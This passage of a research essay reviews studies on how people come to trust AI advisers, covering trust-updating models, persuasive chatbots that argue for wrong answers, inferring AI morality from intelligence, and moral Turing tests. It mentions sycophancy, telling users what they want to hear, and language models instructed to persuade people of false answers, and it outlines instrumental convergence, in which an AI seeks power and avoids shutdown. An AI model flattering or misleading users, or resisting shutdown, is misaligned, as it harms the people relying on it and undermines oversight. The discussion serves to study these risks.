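Trust carries over because each new value of α and β is calculated from the previous one. One failure after 20 successes lowers trust by about 0.10, whereas one more success would have raised it by about 0.003. The machine then needs 33 successes in a row to bring trust back to 0.92. After 200 successes, the same failure barely lowers trust because it is a small part of a long record.

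Even if both had a weight of 1, the failure would lower trust more than a success would raise it, because the record is so one-sided. Trust would then fall from 0.92 to 0.88. However, when Guo and Yang fitted the model to the drone data, wᶠ was generally larger than wˢ, which suggests that people do count failures more heavily.

If the machine succeeds with a constant probability r, trust approaches a fixed value in the long run:

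r·wˢ / (r·wˢ + (1 − r)·wᶠ)

For a machine that is right 95% of the time, the weights in the example give a trust level of 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 3), or about 0.86. A trust rating is not an estimate of accuracy, so the lower number does not mean that the person trusts the machine too little. The weights are made up and probably count errors too heavily. With them, predicted trust after 40 trials with Yang and colleagues' three aids would be 44, 57 and 73 out of 100, but participants' actual ratings ended at 57, 74 and 82.

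To test the model, Guo and Yang predicted each of 39 participants' trust ratings from the other 38 people's data, the participant's own first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models, although Guo and Yang had modified those to use only the machine's record. This is a good result, but it is not independent evidence that trust settles, because they built the model to match a pattern that researchers had already found in the same data.

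The model did not fit everyone well. Guo and Yang called the people it fitted well "Bayesian decision makers". They also found "oscillators", whose trust swung up and down, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low whatever the drones did.

The model also assumes that each task either succeeds or fails and that the person immediately sees which. This is reasonable for a threat detector. It holds less well for tax advice, where a mistake may come to light a year later, and it may never hold for the question about the will.

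### Agreement in place of feedback

Guo and Yang's formula needs a value for pᵢ after every task. Suppose a user cannot tell whether advice is right, and counts it as a success whenever it agrees with what she already thought. Their paper does not discuss this case, but the formula applies if r is the rate of agreement instead of the rate of success. With the same weights as before, her long-run trust in a machine that agrees with her 95% of the time is about 0.86. A user who could check the advice would have the same level of trust in a machine that is right 95% of the time.

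She may also trust the better adviser less. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, give a formula for how often two people agree on questions with two possible answers, if their errors are independent:

agreement rate = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Here a is the user's accuracy and b is the adviser's. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. If the user is right 70% of the time and the adviser 95%, they agree on only 68% of questions, and her long-run trust in the adviser is about 0.41. A machine that agrees with her 95% of the time, whether or not she is right, gives the correct answer only 68% of the time, but her long-run trust in it is 0.86. Counting agreement as success would therefore lead her to rely too little on the accurate adviser and too much on the agreeable machine.

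Agreement is still a sensible guide when nothing better is available. Pescetelli and Yeung asked 46 people to judge which of two briefly shown boxes contained more dots. After each judgement, participants heard one of four recorded advisers, two of whom were right 80% of the time and two 60%. Half of the participants got feedback on each trial, but the more accurate advisers had more influence even on those who did not. Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that participants without feedback used their own confidence to judge the advisers. An adviser who disagrees with a confident answer is probably wrong, but disagreement with a guess is little evidence of error.

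The method fails when the adviser and the person tend to make the same mistakes, because then they agree confidently on wrong answers. This could easily happen with a language model, which may share many common human errors because it learns from human writing and preferences. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, would make agreement an even worse guide.

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested the idea with machine advice. They recruited 301 people online to predict whether participants in real speed-dating events had wanted to see their dates again. For the first 20 predictions, each person had help from one of three models. All three were right 70% of the time, but one agreed with the majority's answer in 40% of cases, another in 70% and the third in 100%. Lu and Yin chose cases on which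 people felt confident, including some where most people were wrong. They did not tell anyone which answers were correct.

All three models then gave identical advice on ten harder cases. People who had seen the most agreement followed this advice more often than those who had seen the least, including when it was wrong. They also thought their model was more accurate, competent and reliable, although its accuracy was the same.

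In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants the model's overall accuracy, either 50% or 80%, after the first 20 cases. Reliance then depended on this figure, and earlier agreement no longer had a significant effect, even though participants still did not know which answers had been wrong. The user with the will has no such figure for moral advice, so she is in the same position as the participants in Lu and Yin's first experiment.

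### Chatbots that are always wrong

Unlike drone alarms and dating predictions, which are brief signals, a chatbot can argue for its answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) reports four experiments on how people respond to a chatbot's record over several conversations.

Participants first answered 30 questions with two possible answers, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and said how confident they were. One question was whether a billiard ball has a smoother surface than the Earth would have if scaled down to the same size. Participants got about half of the questions right. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue as persuasively as it could for a particular answer. To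 establish a track record, it argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant, and Jones and colleagues measured how often participants adopted its answer. The researchers had told participants that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically.

| Experiment | Adviser | Feedback after each conversation | Always right before | Right half the time before | Always wrong before |
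|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbot | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Chatbot | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Chatbot | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | Chatbot | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3 | One-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3 | One-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4 | Chatbot | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | Human | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

*Share of participants who adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.*

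In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after every conversation. They adjusted their trust to the chatbot's record, but by less than the record warranted. After four wrong answers in a row, 61% still adopted its fifth answer. This figure overstates the problem, because the fifth question was one the participant had felt especially unsure about, and Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched answers by chance. The participants also rated this chatbot at only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, so many of them followed advice from a source they had rated as unreliable.

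The second experiment repeated the first with 128 students but gave them no feedback, and the chatbot's record made almost no difference. The chatbot that had been wrong four times persuaded 89% of participants, and the one that had been right four times persuaded 90%.

In their third experiment, with 420 students, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned whether participants received feedback and made persuasion harder. The last question was now the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the chatbot always had to talk the participant out of a right answer. With feedback, the chatbot with the good record succeeded 67% of the time and the one with the bad record 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which did not differ significantly.

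Some participants got only a one-line hint giving the supposed answer. Hints persuaded fewer people than conversations did, but when participants got feedback, a good record made hints more persuasive too. On the main measure, this benefit was not significantly smaller for hints than for conversations. People may therefore learn that a source tends to be right, as they would with a drone's alarm, without forming a bond with it. The chatbot's arguments would then add to its influence separately.

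In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues analysed answers from 263 people, some of whom were advised by a chatbot and others by another participant. All of them got feedback. Over all five conversations, people agreed with the chatbot 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time. In the last conversation, they agreed with the chatbot 90% of the time if its record was perfect and 55% if it was mixed, but a perfect record hardly helped the human advisers. Jones and colleagues suggest that human advisers often gave poor explanations even for right answers. For example, one who was discussing a balloon argued that helium "makes it defy gravity".

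Participants in the second experiment learned nothing without feedback, whereas those in the dot-counting study did. The second experiment's design may explain the difference. Jones and colleagues had every chatbot agree with the participant exactly twice in the first four conversations, so participants could not use agreement to tell which chatbot was accurate. The two studies' results are consistent if people without feedback mostly judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them.

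However, participants did notice the chatbot's errors. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, when the chatbot disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. They also estimated afterwards that the always-wrong chatbot had made more errors. But in the fifth conversation, they followed the chatbot just as often whether it had previously been right or wrong. They could evidently reject an answer without becoming more sceptical of the chatbot.

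### A high start and few corrections

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots starts high and is lost rather than gained. In their fourth experiment, participants deferred to the chatbot in 83% of disagreements in the first conversation, compared with 50% for human advisers. After the chatbot had built a perfect record, the rate was 90%, which was not a significant increase. The researchers had expected people to be wary at first and to defer only once the chatbot had proved itself.

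The evidence that trust starts high is strong, but the claim that it does not grow needs qualification. A chatbot that already persuades 83% of people has little room to improve. The comparison was also uneven, because most of the chatbot's first arguments were for true answers, while only half of its last ones were. When Jones and colleagues compared the last conversations with first conversations in which the chatbot was equally likely to argue for a true or a false answer, its success rate rose from 74% to 90%, a barely significant difference. A different correction gave a weaker result. A good record therefore probably adds some trust, though less than a bad record removes.

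Other studies give mixed support for the idea that trust mostly declines with use. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) found that people's trust in an AI system fell as they worked through 15 cases, but the effect of experience was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for the experimental manipulation.

A high starting point is not entirely new either. Liu and colleagues' participants began at about 77 out of 100, and α₀ was on average larger than β₀ in Guo and Yang's data. Guo and Yang's formula can also produce the pattern that Jones and colleagues describe. If someone starts at α = 8 and β = 2 instead of 2 and 2, with the same weights as before, her trust begins at 0.80. Four successes raise it only to 0.86, whereas four failures cut it to 0.36. The older view that failures weigh more than successes is therefore still tenable.

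The role of feedback changes more. Participants in the older experiments mostly learned how the machine had done, or could easily see its failures, so those experiments show how trust changes when people know the machine's record. Jones and colleagues found that people adjusted their trust almost not at all without feedback. Their trust then stays roughly where it began, which for chatbots is high. A person's trust may be steady because she has learned from long experience how reliable a machine is, or equally because she has never found out when it was wrong.

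This difference matters when a person uses one assistant for several kinds of question. If the tax office corrects her return, she learns that the assistant made a mistake. She may get no such correction when the assistant gives her bad advice about her brother, because, as Jones and colleagues note, feedback on interpersonal matters may be missing altogether. Her trust in its moral advice will then come from elsewhere, such as her general view of chatbots, its tax answers, or how often it sides with her.

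These experiments do not show how much of her trust would carry over from tax to family matters. The experiments used questions with correct answers, and Jones and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results extend to ethics, where people hold stronger views. For example, someone with no firm opinion about how the Earth compares with a billiard ball may be quite sure what she owes her mother. In another experiment, an adviser's past quality did not alter its influence on moral judgements.

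Five conversations in one sitting are also not much like months of daily use. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) observes that most studies of trust in language models use set tasks or controlled settings, so researchers still know little about how trust develops in ordinary use.

Even a person who gets prompt feedback may not know which kind of trust to withdraw. People have reason to lower performance trust after an honest error and moral trust after an attempt to mislead. After the first experiment, Jones and colleagues asked participants how likely it was that the chatbot's wrong statements were honest errors, and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers. For the chatbot that was always wrong, the average ratings were 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7, so participants who had seen it fail every time still could not tell which explanation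 was right.

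## Inferring good character from high ability

When people never learn whether an assistant's moral advice was good, its intelligence is an obvious substitute for judging it. The user with the hundred tax answers may reason that her assistant is very intelligent, that anything so intelligent must understand right and wrong, and that it will therefore want what is best for her family. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) tested whether people make this inference. Across nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants, they found that people expected a more intelligent AI to be more moral.

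People judge each other on two broad dimensions, morality (whether someone means well) and competence (whether they can do what they intend), and their view of one affects their view of the other. In a 2018 study that Myers and Everett cite, Stellar and Willer found that people considered someone less competent after learning that he had behaved immorally, although the same people said that character should not matter to job performance.

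In a 2026 preprint, Scott Claessens and Jim Everett asked people about AI in general and about 20 specific systems. Ratings of performance and ratings of morality each predicted how much people trusted the systems. If people also infer morality from performance, a good record could raise trust both directly and by making the system seem more ethical.

### The nine studies

In Study 1a, participants read a short description of either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. In the description, experts had tested the agent thoroughly and found its intelligence either extremely high or very low. Myers and Everett told participants to assume that the experts were right. Participants then rated how intelligent, moral, trustworthy and dangerous they expected the agent to be, from 1 ("Not at all") to 7 ("Very much"). Other participants read about an agent with very high or very low morality instead.

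Such a comparison shows that people associate intelligence with morality, but they might still doubt that making an AI smarter would make it morally better. In Study 1b, participants therefore rated an agent of very low intelligence, read that its intelligence had suddenly increased, and rated it again. OmegaAI's increase came from a breakthrough in machine learning, and Tom's came from a pill. Since the breakthrough concerned only intelligence, participants had little reason to think that the developers had also improved the AI's ethics.

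Studies 2a and 2b repeated the two designs with a narrower definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goals one has. Study 3 asked participants directly how much a rise in intelligence would change the agent's other traits. Four pilot studies covered AI only.

The table gives the results for AI as Cohen's d, which is the difference between average ratings divided by a measure of how much ratings vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. In the before-and-after studies, the divisor is how much the changes in people's ratings vary, so those figures are not strictly comparable with the others.

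| Study | What differed or changed | Morality | Trustworthiness | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | Experts predict that AI will surpass humans, or never match them | +0.48 | +0.40 | +0.70 |
| Pilot B | An AI does brilliantly or badly at vaccine research | +0.63 | +1.13 | −0.22 |
| Pilot C | An AI like ChatGPT becomes superintelligent | +0.22 | −0.16 | +0.80 |
| Pilot D | A basic autonomous AI becomes superintelligent | +0.38 | +0.37 | +0.68 |
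| 1a | High or low intelligence | +0.76 | +1.16 | 0.00 |
| 1b | Intelligence shoots up from a very low level | +0.78 | +1.02 | +0.01 |
| 2a | High or low ability to achieve goals | +0.89† | +1.32 | −0.08 |
| 2b | Ability to achieve goals shoots up | +1.07† | +1.05 | −0.17 |
| 3 | As in 2b, but participants estimate the change themselves | +0.92† | +0.78 | +0.46 |

*Effect of higher intelligence on ratings of the AI. † marks ratings of moral motivation only. The effects on danger in Studies 1a, 1b and 2a were not statistically significant.*

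Higher intelligence made the AI seem more moral every time, but participants still did not consider it good. In Study 1a, the average morality rating was 2.55 for the unintelligent AI and 3.49 for the highly intelligent one, still below the middle of the scale. In all six studies that asked about morality in general, participants rated even the highly intelligent AI as less moral than an average person.

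The size of the effect also seems to depend on where the AI starts. In Pilot C it began slightly ahead of current chatbots, and superintelligence raised its morality rating by only 0.24 points, compared with 1.11 points in Study 1b, where it began with very low intelligence. A good part of the effect may therefore come from people's low opinion of stupid machines. Studies 1a and 2a cannot rule this out, because they included no AI of ordinary intelligence. (Pilot B is hard to interpret for another reason, which Myers and Everett acknowledge: finding a vaccine is a good deed as well as a clever one.)

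Participants in Study 1a also made the reverse inference, judging a highly moral AI more intelligent than an immoral one. This looks like a halo effect, in which a good impression of one trait spreads to all the others. Myers and Everett reply that a simple halo effect would not vary so much in size across traits and agents. The danger ratings are probably their best evidence, because a halo effect should have made the more intelligent AI seem safer, and participants mostly did not see it that way.

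### How people judge an intelligent human

In Study 1a, high intelligence raised the morality rating of Tom, a human, from 4.25 to 4.85, an increase that did not differ significantly from OmegaAI's. In Study 1b, Tom's rating rose by only 0.23 points, while OmegaAI's rose by 1.11. Myers and Everett conclude that people link intelligence with morality more strongly in AI than in humans. They find this remarkable because humans depend on cooperation, which gives an intelligent person practical reasons to treat others decently that a machine may lack.

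The evidence that the link is stronger for AI is mixed. The difference appeared in the two studies in which participants rated the same agent before and after a change, but not in Study 3, when researchers asked about the change directly. Tom's ratings also started near the middle of the scale, and OmegaAI's near the bottom. People may assume that a human of any intelligence has ordinary decency, but that a machine has none until it is intelligent enough to work out what decency requires. Myers and Everett suggest something similar.

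The contrast between OmegaAI and Tom is much clearer for trust. In Study 1a, intelligence raised trust in OmegaAI as much as morality did. The highly intelligent version scored 1.59 points higher on trustworthiness than the unintelligent one, and the highly moral version scored 1.58 points higher than the immoral one. For Tom, morality mattered far more, with a gap of 4.00 points compared with 0.67 for intelligence.

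However, some of that trust is probably performance trust, which a single question about trustworthiness cannot separate from moral trust. The morality ratings come closer to measuring moral trust, and intelligence changed them less.

High intelligence does not always improve a person's moral reputation. In a 2022 study by Koverola and colleagues, people associated superhuman mental abilities with immorality when a human had gained them through neurotechnology. Myers and Everett suggest that enhancing a human offends people's sense of what is natural, an objection that would not apply to a machine because it is already artificial.

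### Understanding morality and caring about it

A more intelligent AI may well understand moral norms better, but it might not care about them. An intelligent psychopath can predict what other people will call wrong and do it anyway. In Studies 2a, 2b and 3, Myers and Everett therefore replaced the general question about morality with three questions on moral competence and three on moral motivation. The competence questions covered the agent's knowledge of moral norms, its ability to predict whether its actions will have good or bad outcomes, and its ability to explain why an action was right or wrong. The motivation questions covered its concern to avoid harm, motivation to help others, and fairness.

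Participants in Study 2a rated OmegaAI's moral competence at 2.08 when its intelligence was low and 4.01 when it was high, and its moral motivation at 2.77 and 4.03. Participants in Study 2b expected a sudden rise in intelligence to improve competence by about 2.5 points and motivation by about 1.8. People therefore expected intelligence to improve an AI's moral competence more than its moral motivation, but they expected large gains in both.

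The finding about motivation is more troubling. Myers and Everett defined intelligence only as skill at reaching one's goals, "whatever they may be", so the definition gave participants no reason to expect better goals from greater intelligence. In Study 3, participants still endorsed the connection when asked directly.

One of the three motivation questions is ambiguous because it defines fairness partly as being unbiased and impartial. Someone could think a machine is impartial because it has no friends to favour, without thinking it cares about justice. That might inflate the motivation score somewhat. The answers to the questions about avoiding harm and helping others are harder to explain this way.

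### More trust without less fear

Higher intelligence raised an AI's perceived danger in four of the nine studies, made no significant difference in three and lowered it slightly in two, although people who thought a smarter AI more moral and trustworthy might be expected to fear it less. Myers and Everett write that trust rose with intelligence in all the studies, but their supplementary table for Pilot C shows a small fall.

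The researchers suggest that intelligence affects perceived danger in two opposite ways, making an agent more capable of harm but also making it seem better motivated. The results of Study 3 fit this explanation. Participants who expected a larger rise in the agent's moral motivation also expected it to become more trustworthy and less dangerous, while expecting a larger rise in moral competence did not predict expecting less danger. These are correlations between people's ratings, so they do not show that the expected motives caused the trust.

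Myers and Everett worry that belief in an AI's good motives could weaken an otherwise reasonable fear. That could happen, but the results are somewhat reassuring, because many people evidently expect a superintelligent machine to be both more moral and more dangerous. The results are also evidence against treating fear as the opposite of trust, as some questionnaires do. The widely used Trust in Automation Scale, for example, scores an expectation of harmful outcomes as a lack of trust.

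### From OmegaAI to a real assistant

OmegaAI does not exist, and participants knew almost nothing about it except how intelligent it was. Asking them to rate its morality practically invited them to infer its morality from its intelligence. The questionnaire also had no "Does Not Fit" option, unlike Ullman and Malle's. Users of a real assistant can judge it by much more, such as its tone, what it refuses to do and what they think of the company behind it. Everett and colleagues stress that trust varies from one AI system to another, so findings about OmegaAI may not apply to ChatGPT.

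The samples and measures are limited too. All participants were UK residents recruited online, and they answered single questions about general morality, trust and danger. Nobody had to decide whether to follow an AI's advice. *Experimental Studies on Perceptions of AI Intelligence and Morality, 2022-2025* (Everett, 2026), the archived record of the data, dates the collection to 2023. Few people then had long experience of chatbots, so today's users might answer differently.

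Knowing more about AI made little difference at the time. Participants who said they were familiar with AI mostly made the same inference as everyone else, and in two studies so did those who scored well on a short quiz. The quiz covered only basic points, such as which customer-service tools use AI, so it cannot show whether a deeper understanding would help.

### The orthogonality thesis

Myers and Everett think it is risky to infer morality from intelligence because of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The philosophers Nick Bostrom (2012) and Stuart Armstrong (2013) defended this thesis, though Armstrong made exceptions for goals that are too complex to be feasible and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence.

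The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is the ability to model the world, predict what will happen and choose actions that serve a goal.
2. No set of facts about how the world is can settle how it ought to be, as David Hume argued, unless one adds some value or goal.
3. An agent can therefore get better at predicting and planning without changing what it ultimately wants.
4. So a highly intelligent agent could have goals that leave no room for human welfare.

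Bostrom's best-known example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. More intelligence would make it better at this, and it might use human bodies as raw material without any ill will towards people. Armstrong says that expecting intelligence to bring morality is like asking how well a chess computer must play before it starts feeding the hungry.

Greater intelligence could even make matters worse. Intelligent agents with very different goals might all try to acquire resources, gain power and avoid shutdown, because these are useful for almost any goal, an idea called instrumental convergence. If this is right, people who trust an AI more because it is more intelligent may be placing the most trust in the systems that would do the most harm if that trust were misplaced.

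The thesis is only that intelligence and bad goals can occur together, with no claim about how often they do. Myers and Everett accept that it is compatible with a correlation between intelligence and good behaviour in actual systems. Elsewhere, however, they write that we should infer nothing about an AI's goals from its intelligence, which does not follow from the thesis. If companies put the most safety work into their most capable models, capability is some evidence of good behaviour, even though it doesn't cause it.

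### The case for the inference

Some philosophers have thought that intelligence and goodness are closely connected. Socrates held that virtue is a kind of knowledge and that nobody knowingly does wrong. Many moral realists believe that there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks of them, and a more intelligent agent should discover such facts more easily. Thomas Nagel and Russ Shafer-Landau have argued that recognizing a moral reason is enough to motivate a rational agent. If the last two claims are true, a sufficiently intelligent machine would find out what is right and want to do it.

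The argument depends mostly on the claim about motivation, because without it an AI might discover that lying is wrong and go on lying. Psychopaths seem to be a counterexample to this claim, but a realist can reply that they know only what other people call wrong and have never grasped why it is wrong. This may be correct, but it does not help a user decide whether to trust an assistant, because she cannot tell whether it has grasped moral reasons in this demanding sense.

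Some empirical evidence also supports the inference. Myers and Everett cite two studies, by Takemoto (2026) and by Zaim bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), as evidence that more capable language models tend to match human moral judgements better. Both studies used the "Moral Machine" dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. On this evidence, participants who expected a more intelligent AI to be more moral were roughly right about the models people actually use.

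Myers and Everett reply that the match comes largely from deliberate training and testing. Developers train models on people's preferences and on written principles, then test them for harmful behaviour before release. Capable models that lack this training, or have been retrained to remove its effects, do not match human judgements in the same way. People may therefore be right for the wrong reason, and their inference could fail if competition led companies to spend less on safety. The belief could even contribute to lower spending, since people who think smarter AI is automatically safer have less reason to demand safety work.

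This is a good reply, although Myers and Everett do not give figures for how much of the match would disappear without such training. Some of it might remain, because a model trained on more human writing should also contain more information about human moral opinion. They grant that capability helps with moral competence, but their participants also inferred moral motivation, and a match with human judgements is weak evidence of that. Training can make a model behave as if it cared about people without giving it any concern for them, and separate tests are needed to find out whether models' behaviour matches their stated moral judgements. The user with the will would learn more about her assistant's ethics from how the company trained and tested it than from its tax answers.

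### The belief that machines have nothing to gain

People may also trust a machine morally because they think it has no selfish motives, whether or not they think it is especially intelligent. For example, a user with a question about a will may trust an AI assistant more than her aunt, because the aunt may be hoping for a share of the money and the assistant will inherit nothing.

Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, studied this belief in companies that check whether they follow ethical rules. They distinguish moral decision-making (working out what is right) from moral compliance (upholding rules that others have already agreed). People tend to dislike the idea of AI making moral decisions, but Nyilasy and colleagues expected them to welcome it as an enforcer, because a machine has no selfish motives such as wanting a bonus.

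In the first study, participants read about an athletic shoe company that wanted to keep its manufacturing ethical although it had financial reasons to cut corners. Either an AI called Evalu8 or one of the company's executives checked the manufacturing. Participants were slightly more willing to buy the shoes when the AI did the checking (4.88 versus 4.53 out of 7). A second study found similar gaps for milk and T-shirts among 396 Australian students.

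The third study, about a bank, asked participants directly about motives. They thought the AI was less likely than the human to have ulterior motives (3.02 versus 4.36) and rated the bank higher when it used the AI (5.24 versus 4.21). A statistical analysis suggested that the difference in perceived motives partly explained the difference in ratings.

Nyilasy and colleagues then tried to confirm this in an experiment with 601 people. They told some participants that the checker, whether AI or human, had previously put profit before ethical guidelines. If the AI's advantage came from its apparent lack of selfish motives, this news should have removed it. The news made people much less willing to buy, but the AI kept the same small advantage. Nyilasy and colleagues conclude that people have a deep-seated belief in human selfishness. The result is ambiguous because participants still attributed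 worse motives to the human after the news, so the experiment never made the perceived motives equal. However, people readily suspected the AI of bad motives when they heard that it had behaved badly, and their average rating of its ulterior motives rose from 2.89 to 4.84.

In a fifth study, 302 people rated whether an AI or a human called Everett would produce more ethical results, on a scale from 0 (human) to 100 (AI). The average was 46.9 for enforcing agreed rules and 34.5 for deciding what the rules should be. As Nyilasy and colleagues had predicted, people found the AI more acceptable as an enforcer, but on average they did not prefer it even in that role. The AI may have done better in the earlier studies because it was compared with people in companies that paid executives according to profit. Those studies also mostly measured willingness to buy a product, which is a very indirect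 sign of moral trust.

The belief that machines are not greedy is reasonable. An AI has no bank account, and a company worried about bribery has some reason to prefer a checker that cannot spend a bribe. But a system without greed may still lack goodwill, and the people who own or configure it may have selfish motives. A clothing company could set Evalu8 to overlook its cheapest suppliers. Similarly, the assistant has no stake in the mother's estate, but its developer has a commercial interest in keeping the user happy, which may not be good for her brother.

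### Distrust of people

If people turn to machines because they suspect other people's motives, those who trust people least should turn to machines most. In *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) looked for this pattern among 55 psychology and nursing students in Colombia. They gave each student 30 situations, such as wanting to know when the light bulb was invented or wanting revenge on somebody. For each one, the student chose an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest as a guide.

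Students chose adults 35% of the time, AI 28% and peers 25%. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas then trained a statistical model to predict who would choose AI in three situations where it was popular. Students who reported less trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose AI. The researchers call this "deferred trust", in which people who distrust other people transfer their trust to a machine that seems more neutral or competent.

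The evidence for this is weak. The three models scored only between 0.54 and 0.63 on the better test, which measures how often a model ranks a student who chose AI above one who did not. Guessing would score 0.5. Their average precision, a measure of how well they pick out the students who chose AI, was above 0.86 in all three situations, but a high figure is easy to reach when most students choose AI. The sample was also small, and a correlation cannot show that distrust of people drove anyone towards AI.

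Students chose AI about 74% of the time in a group of nine mostly factual situations, but they generally preferred to take social and moral questions to other people.

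## Why machine-written moral answers seem good

People who say they would rather ask another person a moral question often think well of a machine's answer once they read it, especially if they do not know a machine wrote it. Most of the research behind this finding used models that are now several generations old, but it also shows that readers respond to how an answer is written, whether they accept its verdict and who they think wrote it, all of which can favor a bad answer.

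### Ratings with the author hidden

In a moral Turing test, people try to tell a machine's moral answers from a person's. Allen and colleagues, who proposed the test, recognized that a machine could fail it by giving noticeably better answers than people do, so they suggested a comparative version in which judges decide whose answers are morally better.

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran both versions of the test with GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. They showed 286 US adults ten pairs of short passages about why an act was or was not wrong. The acts ranged from holding a passer-by at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and a student in an introductory philosophy course wrote the other. The researchers picked the best student passages from a class of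 68 but always used GPT-4's first attempt.

Participants first compared the passages without being told that a machine had written any, and only seven guessed. They rated the author of GPT-4's passages as more intelligent, rational, fair, trustworthy and virtuous, and as a better person. They also agreed with GPT-4 more often. Their ratings did not differ significantly for compassion, emotion or bias. The preference was consistent across people but modest. Across the ten pairs, participants chose GPT-4 as the more trustworthy author only one or two more times than the student, on average. For intelligence, the margin was about three pairs.

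Nearly everyone thinks armed robbery is wrong, so for cases like that the ratings mostly compared explanations, not verdicts. Participants also thought they were rating people, and about half believed that undergraduates had written everything, so when they rated the author's character highly, they had a human author in mind. The ratings show that GPT-4 could write like someone readers would trust, but readers can learn very little about how an author behaves from a paragraph on why robbery is wrong.

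The students, who had written a few sentences for a class exercise, were also weak competition. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, human advisers often explained even right answers badly. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared a later OpenAI model, GPT-4o, with a professional, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the New York Times column "The Ethicist". Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. The Decoder reports that 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found the two about equally nuanced.

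The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such results should be treated with caution because the column's dilemmas are so difficult. When a question is hard, lay readers may not be able to tell a wise answer from one that only sounds wise.

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School therefore also asked people who knew more about ethics. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) describes a 2023 pilot study that used twenty dilemmas from the same column. All twenty appeared after GPT-4's release, so the model was unlikely to have seen Appiah's answers in training. The researchers also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that differences in style would matter less. The readers were 100 people recruited online, 69 business students, and a panel of clergy and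 academics, 17 of whom replied.

Readers who rated single pieces of advice found GPT-4's about as useful as Appiah's. Readers who saw both chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. Online participants chose it 59.6% of the time, experts 55.5% and students 51.3%, but only the online participants' preference was statistically significant.

The expert panel is the most informative part of these comparisons, because a pastor or a moral philosopher should notice errors that other readers miss. Its judgments are evidence that GPT-4's advice was not obviously bad. But 17 people are too few to show that the advice was as good as Appiah's. They were also asked which advice was more useful, and useful advice can set out the considerations clearly and suggest a next step but still recommend the wrong thing.

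### What readers believe about the author

People usually know that they are talking to a chatbot. Meincke and colleagues tested how much this knowledge matters in their main experiment. They recruited 642 people online, and each participant read five of the twenty dilemmas.

- Some participants saw only the dilemma and said whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI 27.4% of the time.
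- Others read both pieces of advice, with the authors named, and said which was more useful. They chose the AI's advice 46.8% of the time.
- The rest did the same without knowing who had written what, and chose the AI's advice 53.7% of the time.

Meincke and colleagues conclude that people's aversion to AI advice shrinks once they see how good it is. That may be true, but the first group answered a different question from the other two. Someone can prefer to consult a human expert and still find a particular piece of AI advice more useful. The researchers acknowledge that some of the rise from 27% to 47% may therefore come from the change of wording. The comparison between the second and third groups does not have this problem. The AI's share was about seven percentage points lower when people were told who had written the advice, although the advice was the same.

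Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) studied the same question from the reader's side in *A moral Turing test*, which involved Google DeepMind. They collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and two older OpenAI GPT-3.5 models, davinci-002 and davinci-003. Some scenarios had no moral content, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Others were impersonal dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway boxcar towards one person to save five. The rest were personal dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

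New participants read these answers and guessed whether a person or an AI had written each one, earning a small payment each time they were right. They also said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the reasons for it. They guessed correctly 64% of the time when the machine was davinci-002 and 71% when it was davinci-003. They agreed more with people's answers to the non-moral questions, but more with the machines' answers to the personal dilemmas. In all three kinds of scenario, they agreed less with answers they believed came from a machine, whether or not they were right about the source.

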